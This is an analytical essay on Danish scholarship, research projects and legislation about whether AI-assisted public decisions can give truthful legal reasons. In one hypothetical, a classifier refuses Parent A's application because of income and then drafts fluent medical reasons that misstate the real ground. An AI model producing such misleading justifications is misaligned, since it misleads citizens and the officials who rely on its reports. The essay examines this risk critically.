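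Their objection is strongest for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend on bail, because an official cannot check them when they are made. They expressly exclude algorithms whose output a human can verify independently. A senior official could check a draft refusal for Parent A against the medical file and the statute, so their objection might not apply to a carefully checked draft, but it does apply if the official merely signs it.

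### The 2025 reply and the requirement of truth

In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend the universal inscrutability argument. They agree with Sarid and Ben-Zvi that a legal explanation must justify, but deny that justifying reasons have to come from anyone's motives. A caseworker's motives are hidden and may have little to do with what makes the decision lawful. When officials explain a decision, they reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out their own. Slosser and Olsen think that if an AI system can supply such reasons as well as a human can, only the quality of the reasons matters. They add that AI may be preferable, because people tend to invent flattering explanations of their behaviour afterwards.

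This is a good answer to anyone who wants to know a caseworker's private feelings. If she dislikes Parent A but applies the statute correctly, for reasons the municipality would give to anyone, her dislike does not belong in the letter. But Sarid and Ben-Zvi already write of "official" motivating reasons and accept that complex organisations can have them. Slosser and Olsen also cite them for the view that black-box AI should not be used in legal decisions, which is stronger than the claim about a normative cost. The remaining disagreement is over whether the institution must have acted on the reasons it gives or whether good reasons are enough.

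Danish law gives some support to Sarid and Ben-Zvi here. The chapter itself states that an explanation must be truthful and correctly set out the grounds that "support" the decision. The working paper by Olsen and colleagues had "led to" instead of "support". The chapter does not comment on the change, which may be only a matter of style. But the two verbs set different tests, because good reasons found afterwards can support a decision without having led to it.

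Guidance for Danish officials uses the stricter version. *KlarRet 17* (2021), a guide from Copenhagen's citizens' adviser (Borgerrådgiveren), tells municipal staff that reasons must always give a true and full account of the circumstances and considerations that led to the decision. The German and EU rules in Olsen's own comparison also refer to the reasons that gave rise to a decision or determined it.

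A convincing draft can therefore misstate the real grounds for a decision. According to the working paper, a classifier, a program that sorts cases into outcomes, may pick up legally irrelevant features, such as a citizen's gender or income, or even the punctuation in the case notes. Suppose the program marks Parent A's application for refusal because of the parent's income, then produces a fluent paragraph that cites the right provision and describes the child's illness correctly. If a busy official signs it without assessing the illness, the municipality tells Parent A that it refused for medical reasons, although no person made that medical judgement and the parent's income determined the outcome.

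If the official reads the file and independently concludes that the illness is not serious, the same paragraph becomes true. She has adopted the reasons, and the municipality has acted on them through her. The program's earlier output is no more relevant than a colleague's first guess. Olsen's position is convincing for decisions made this way, but it depends on how thoroughly the official reviews the case, which readers cannot tell from the text of the decision.

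The administrative Turing test would not reveal a hidden ground either. The senior official compares two texts with each other and with the file, and can catch a wrong provision or an invented fact. But a hidden ground leaves no trace in a well-written draft, and the test rewards the more persuasive draft. Slosser and Olsen themselves warn against persuasive but false explanations, from humans or machines. The chapter mentions the related worry that authorities will supply "retrospective justifications", and argues that decisions made jointly by humans and ADM are likely to be more authentic. It does not show how an official would detect inauthentic ones.

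Human caseworkers can hide their grounds too, for example by citing a diagnosis when the real concern is the budget. Sarid and Ben-Zvi use a case that involved no AI, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match it. American law does not settle a Danish case, but the judgment shows that a court can treat an institution's reason as inadequate because it was not the real one, even when the decision might have been lawful on other grounds.

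An authority can look for hidden grounds without publishing a program's mathematics. It could change the parent's income in a set of files, leave everything else the same, and see whether the drafts change. This is a simple form of explainable AI (XAI), technical methods for making an AI system's output understandable to people. It finds only the factors that someone thinks to test, but the causal information helps establish whether a legal explanation is true. Causal and legal explanations therefore should not be separated so sharply, although Olsen is right that a causal explanation cannot replace a legal one.

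On Verfassungsblog, Olsen and his co-authors were wary of full explainability because they thought it often made models less accurate. The evidence is mixed. Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite researchers whose simple, readable models predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, an opaque program used in the United States, but they also cite others who find a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

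### What Olsen still wants to make public

In the chapter, Olsen and his co-authors call transparency desirable for public trust in AI, but treat it as separate from the reasons an authority owes to an individual citizen. Olsen, Hildebrandt and colleagues also wrote an article on freedom of information, the public's right to see documents that authorities hold. *The Right to Transparency in Public Governance* (2023) examines how far this right extends when an authority uses AI, mainly in Denmark and the EU.

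Olsen and colleagues found that freedom of information law generally covers only documents that already exist. If a municipality never recorded how it tested a system, a journalist who asks for the test results will receive nothing. Authorities can also refuse access to protect a supplier's commercial interests or because a document is internal. There was also no mature standard for documenting AI models, so even a willing authority might not know what to record. They therefore saw more promise in the GDPR and the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because both contain extensive duties to document how AI systems work.

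Such records could help an appeal body or a researcher discover that a system relied on income when it should have considered only the illness and the need for care. Parent A's own right to the information is less certain. Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt note in *Citizens' Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration* that the AI Act has set off a debate about new or wider information rights for citizens affected by AI-based administrative decisions.

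## Current projects and the Danish debate on AI in public decisions

As a fellow at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study in 2023–24, Olsen distinguished between algorithmically informed, algorithmically supported and automated decisions. In Parent A's case, software might inform the decision by finding similar earlier cases for a caseworker to read, support it by recommending or drafting a refusal, or automate it by issuing the refusal itself. European law is strictest on automated decisions, but the boundary between supported and automated decisions is hard to draw, because an official who always follows the recommendation leaves the outcome to the software.

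Besides holding his chair and heading the Legal AI Lab, Olsen is now principal investigator of LEXplain, a Norwegian-funded project on legal reasons and AI. The lab coordinates the law faculty's research, teaching and outreach on AI and, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Legal AI Lab*, seeks partners in industry and computer science. The University of Bergen's conference report *LEXplain Explained* lists him under both Copenhagen and Bergen, but this does not establish that he holds a post in Bergen. Copenhagen's LEXplain page lists him as staff and the Bergen researchers as external, and his most recent article on public AI gives only his Copenhagen affiliation.

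### What explainable AI offers lawyers

Olsen had already helped to survey the technical methods for explaining AI. In *Explainable AI and Law*, Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2023) systematically reviewed the research and classified it by type of legal reasoning and type of algorithm. They found that neither law nor computer science had a commonly accepted definition of explainability, and that researchers disagreed about how to measure the quality of explanations.

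The survey divides the methods into three classes. Some models, such as decision trees, are simple enough for a user to follow directly. Post hoc methods approximate the behaviour of an opaque model, for example by estimating how much each feature of a case contributed to a prediction. Example-based methods explain an output by pointing to particular cases. These methods are closest to how lawyers use precedents, although two cases that a program classifies as similar may differ on the legal point.

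Post hoc methods preserve the original model's performance, but their approximations of what the model did can be wrong. Richmond and colleagues report the criticism that developers should build transparent models from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. They also state that an AI explanation should accurately reflect the process that produced the output.

The survey's main legal finding is that explanation methods do not transfer easily between fields. Criminal courts and administrative tribunals have different procedures and standards of evidence, and legal systems give precedents different weight, so a program developed for one setting may fail to account for what matters in another.

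### LEXplain and hybrid AI

LEXplain runs from 2025 to 2028 with funding from the Research Council of Norway. Its researchers study how public authorities can continue to give proper legal reasons as AI becomes available to decision-makers. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Explainability requirements for AI used in legal decision-making (LEXplain)*, the work has three streams. One covers how requirements to give reasons have developed since the second half of the 20th century. Another covers how far AI can support such reasons, and the last covers how authorities could introduce suitable systems under the EU's AI Act and how these systems might change officials' work. The participants include Thomas Hildebrandt and the Bergen law professors Ragna Aarli and Synne Sæther Mæhle.

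The project studies recommendations to human officials because its researchers expect to learn more from this than from full automation. According to the University of Bergen's *LEXplain explained*, authorities can gain many of the advantages of AI this way while a human keeps control of the decision. That control depends on the official having the time and knowledge to reject a recommendation.

The researchers want to build these recommendations with hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules or structured legal knowledge. Early legal AI used only rules that people had written. Users could follow its reasoning, but it worked only in narrow fields, such as a part of corporate tax law. Language models can handle almost any text, but nobody can follow their reasoning by inspecting their internal calculations. In LEXplain, the researchers plan to combine a language model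 with knowledge drawn from legislation, legal practice and other legal sources.

In Parent A's case, a hybrid system could store the statutory conditions for compensation as a checklist. The language model would search the file for evidence on each condition and draft the reasons for the decision. An official could see which condition the application did not meet and which medical documents the system had relied on, and could easily reject a draft that skipped a condition.

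However, the checklist cannot determine whether the illness is "serious". The language model or the official still has to judge this, and an irrelevant factor such as the parent's income could influence the model's judgement. Hybrid AI helps by making the opaque part of the process smaller and easier to locate, but the official still has to check it.

Olsen presented the project's first draft paper, "Architectures of Legal Justification and XAI for Legal Decision-Making", at a workshop in Paris in May 2025. According to the University of Bergen's *LEXplain kick-off in Paris*, the legal theorist Pierre Brunet challenged the project to examine its use of the term "justificatory explanations". The account does not include his reasons. Slosser and Olsen disagree with Sarid and Ben-Zvi about whether an authority must have acted on the reasons it gives, and a term that combines justifying with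 explaining can obscure that question.

Raphaëlle Xenidis, who teaches law at Sciences Po, argued that justification involves explaining the social and legal context as well as how programmers set up the process. The participants liked the idea that more complex cases need better justifications. Mathilde Cohen, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, then started a discussion of what "quality" means for a justification. The project needs a definition because researchers cannot test whether AI improves legal reasons until they know what makes one statement of reasons better than another.

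At the opening conference in Bergen that December, speakers turned to practical systems. Johan Lindholm of Umeå University discussed how to compute the similarity of cases, and Olsen discussed how to evaluate legal search. Officials must treat similar cases alike, so misjudging which cases are similar can lead to an error of law. LEGALESE had run into this problem when searching for earlier decisions. The project's published results so far include an article by Olsen and his Copenhagen colleague Aysel Küçüksu on the legal basis for public AI.

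### XAIcred, ALIKE and XHAILe

Three other grants pay for more specific tests. Thomas Moeslund of Aalborg University and the Copenhagen law professor Thomas Gammeltoft-Hansen, who both worked on the 2023 survey, lead one of the projects, XAIcred, with Olsen as co-principal investigator. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial Legal Intelligence*, the researchers look for patterns in how Danish asylum decisions assess whether applicants' testimony is trustworthy. Such patterns could show that decision-makers rely on signals they never state, but not whether applicants told the truth, because the data contain only what the decision-makers believed.

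Olsen leads ALIKE, which continues his work on finding precedents. The researchers compare several search methods on CJEU judgments and Danish administrative decisions. One method is the graph neural network, a model that learns from both the content of documents and the links between them. It could therefore combine the citation networks of his earlier research with the text comparison of LEGALESE.

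Hildebrandt leads XHAILe, a project on explainable hybrid AI and accurate legal chatbots, with Olsen as co-principal investigator. Together with ALIKE and IUROPA, a research project on the EU courts, it will build a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. Such a system searches a collection for relevant texts and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Private companies already sell legal RAG systems but publish little about how they work. The researchers will instead use an open-source model and open EU legal data, and create new benchmarks for legal argument.

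They want to test whether a machine can write legal text indistinguishable in quality from human work. This goal has the same weakness as one version of the administrative Turing test, because a text can match human quality and still cite a judgment for something the court never decided. Benchmarks would have to check the sources and legal reasoning separately from the style.

### The missing legal basis for public AI

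An authority can use any of these systems only if the law allows it, and in Denmark it is often unclear whether it does. In *AI i den offentlige sektor*, a forthcoming article in *Politica*, Küçüksu and Olsen describe a "digital graveyard" of public AI projects that never went into use. Between 2020 and 2022, the government, municipalities and regions started 40 trial projects. Of the 22 that had finished by the time of a 2024 evaluation, only six had gone into operation. Legal uncertainty was the second most common problem, after difficulties with data.

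The uncertainty comes mainly from data protection law. Under the GDPR, an authority needs a legal basis to process personal data. A statute that requires a municipality to decide applications normally also provides the basis for using the information needed to decide them. The CJEU requires such laws to be clear, precise and proportionate. It set out this standard in a case about mass surveillance and later repeated it when Latvian tax officials wanted information about cars advertised online. Küçüksu and Olsen point out that the Court has not said whether officials need a clearer legal basis when they use AI to prepare a decision.

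In 2022 Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, considered Asta, a program from the company Schultz that estimated how long newly unemployed people would need contact with a job centre. Employment law authorised a similar program developed by the state, but Datatilsynet held that municipalities could not rely on that authorisation to use Asta. Schultz withdrew Asta.

A year later, Datatilsynet assessed a Copenhagen system for identifying people who might benefit from training and rehabilitation. The Social Services Act requires municipalities to provide such help, but Datatilsynet found the act too general to authorise the system. The agency reasoned that AI can find connections and draw conclusions far beyond what a caseworker could, and that the people concerned were vulnerable.

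Küçüksu and Olsen object that Datatilsynet made a general claim about AI without showing which features of this system made it so intrusive. As far as they can see, the agency did not find that the municipality would use irrelevant information. They accept that opaque systems may need different rules but want regulators to assess each system's properties. Their criticism of the reasoning is fair, but it does not show that the result was wrong. A prediction that someone will need rehabilitation is new information about that person, even if every fact behind it was already in the municipality's files.

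Parliament could continue to authorise one system at a time, as it did when it amended the student grants act so that AI could support decisions on disability supplements. Küçüksu and Olsen consider this too slow. Separate laws for each sector would be more efficient, but a case could fall under two sets of rules, only one of which permits AI. Municipalities also buy systems for use across several sectors. Küçüksu and Olsen therefore recommend a framework law for the whole public sector.

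Norway and Finland provide partial models. The Norwegian government's 2025 proposal for a new public administration act allows authorities to automate their casework if they meet the ordinary procedural requirements, and lets ministers add rules for particular fields. Finland permits fully automated decisions only in simple cases without discretion, and only with rule-based systems, though machine learning may support a human decision. Küçüksu and Olsen see the Finnish distinction as useful for transparency but also see reasons to keep the law technology-neutral, partly because hybrid systems fit neither category neatly.

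They would prefer a separate Danish AI act to a new chapter in the Public Administration Act, which parliament rarely amends. The AI act would state where authorities may not use AI and what safeguards they need elsewhere, and ministers could add detailed rules after consulting one another. The proposal mostly concerns permission and procedure, so it does not contradict Olsen's earlier call for a single standard of explanation. They do accept, however, that ordinary administrative law is not enough to govern the use of AI.

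Küçüksu and Olsen want a Danish act to prohibit some uses of AI, but they also write that the EU's AI Act prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on its use. They argue that Denmark can still regulate when its authorities move from manual casework to AI. A state may well have more freedom to organise its own administration than to restrict companies, but they do not explain how far this would justify outright prohibitions.

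A framework law must also deal with decisions that are automated in practice. In the credit-scoring case *Schufa* (2023), the CJEU held that the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions can apply even when a human formally makes the final decision, if the automated result plays a decisive part. It remains unclear when a recommendation becomes decisive. Küçüksu and Olsen suggest, among other things, that software could offer officials several options instead of one recommendation, so they have to think about the choice.

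In another credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles by which an automated system used their data to reach a result. Küçüksu and Olsen think the Danish duty to give reasons already largely covers this. That seems too optimistic, because the Court requires an explanation of how a program used the applicant's data, and a legal explanation can leave that out.

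### The 2026 bill

In December 2024, the Danish government announced that it wanted to lead the world in using AI in the public sector. Its AI task force is studying how much public-sector labor AI could free up by 2035, so that those resources can go where they are most useful. It has made addressing unclear and outdated legal rules a central priority.

The government sent out a first draft of an AI bill for consultation on 12 February 2026. Twelve days later the prime minister called an election, and the draft lapsed. The Danish digitalisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, sent out a new version, *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), on 14 September, with comments due by 12 October. Its short name is AI-hjemmelsloven, roughly the AI Authorisation Act.

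The bill would give public authorities a general legal basis for developing and using AI systems when they process personal data as part of their work. Computerworld's *Længe ventet lovforslag klar* (2026) presents it as an answer to Datatilsynet's strict approach, which had held up several public AI projects. The article lists the use of personal data to train AI among the matters the bill should clarify. According to Telecompaper's *Denmark publishes draft bill on use of AI by public organisations*, Datatilsynet planned to examine what had changed since the first consultation.

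A general legal basis is close to what Küçüksu and Olsen had recommended, but Olsen had reservations about the bill. On 19 October, Computerworld's *Professor* (2026) reported his view that the bill opens the way for AI in public casework but lacks an essential detail, which the public summary does not identify. The article also discusses the line between decision support and automated decisions, and what authorities must be able to do before they start using AI.

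David Ulrik Kristiansen, the founder of the firm Mimer Cybersecurity, had already attacked the bill in September in Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026), under a headline that called it dangerous and said it "invites illegal practice". He objected that the bill does not state clearly enough how humans are to keep control. After *Schufa*, this is a legal problem as well as a practical one. If officials routinely approve whatever the software recommends, a court may treat their decisions as automated, and a law that authorises only decision support would not cover them.

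Danish businesses are cautious too. Nielsen (2026), in *Ny analyse*, reports a study by the Danish Bar and Law Society in which nearly 60% of the companies surveyed wanted authorities to label decisions made wholly or partly with AI. Only 7% thought AI could be used for decisions in complex cases. The AI Act already requires authorities to inform people when using a high-risk system in decisions about them, but it exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A general label would cover those systems too, but it would not show whether an official had checked the program's reasons.

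The consultation has closed, but the government does not appear to have introduced the bill in parliament by early December 2026.
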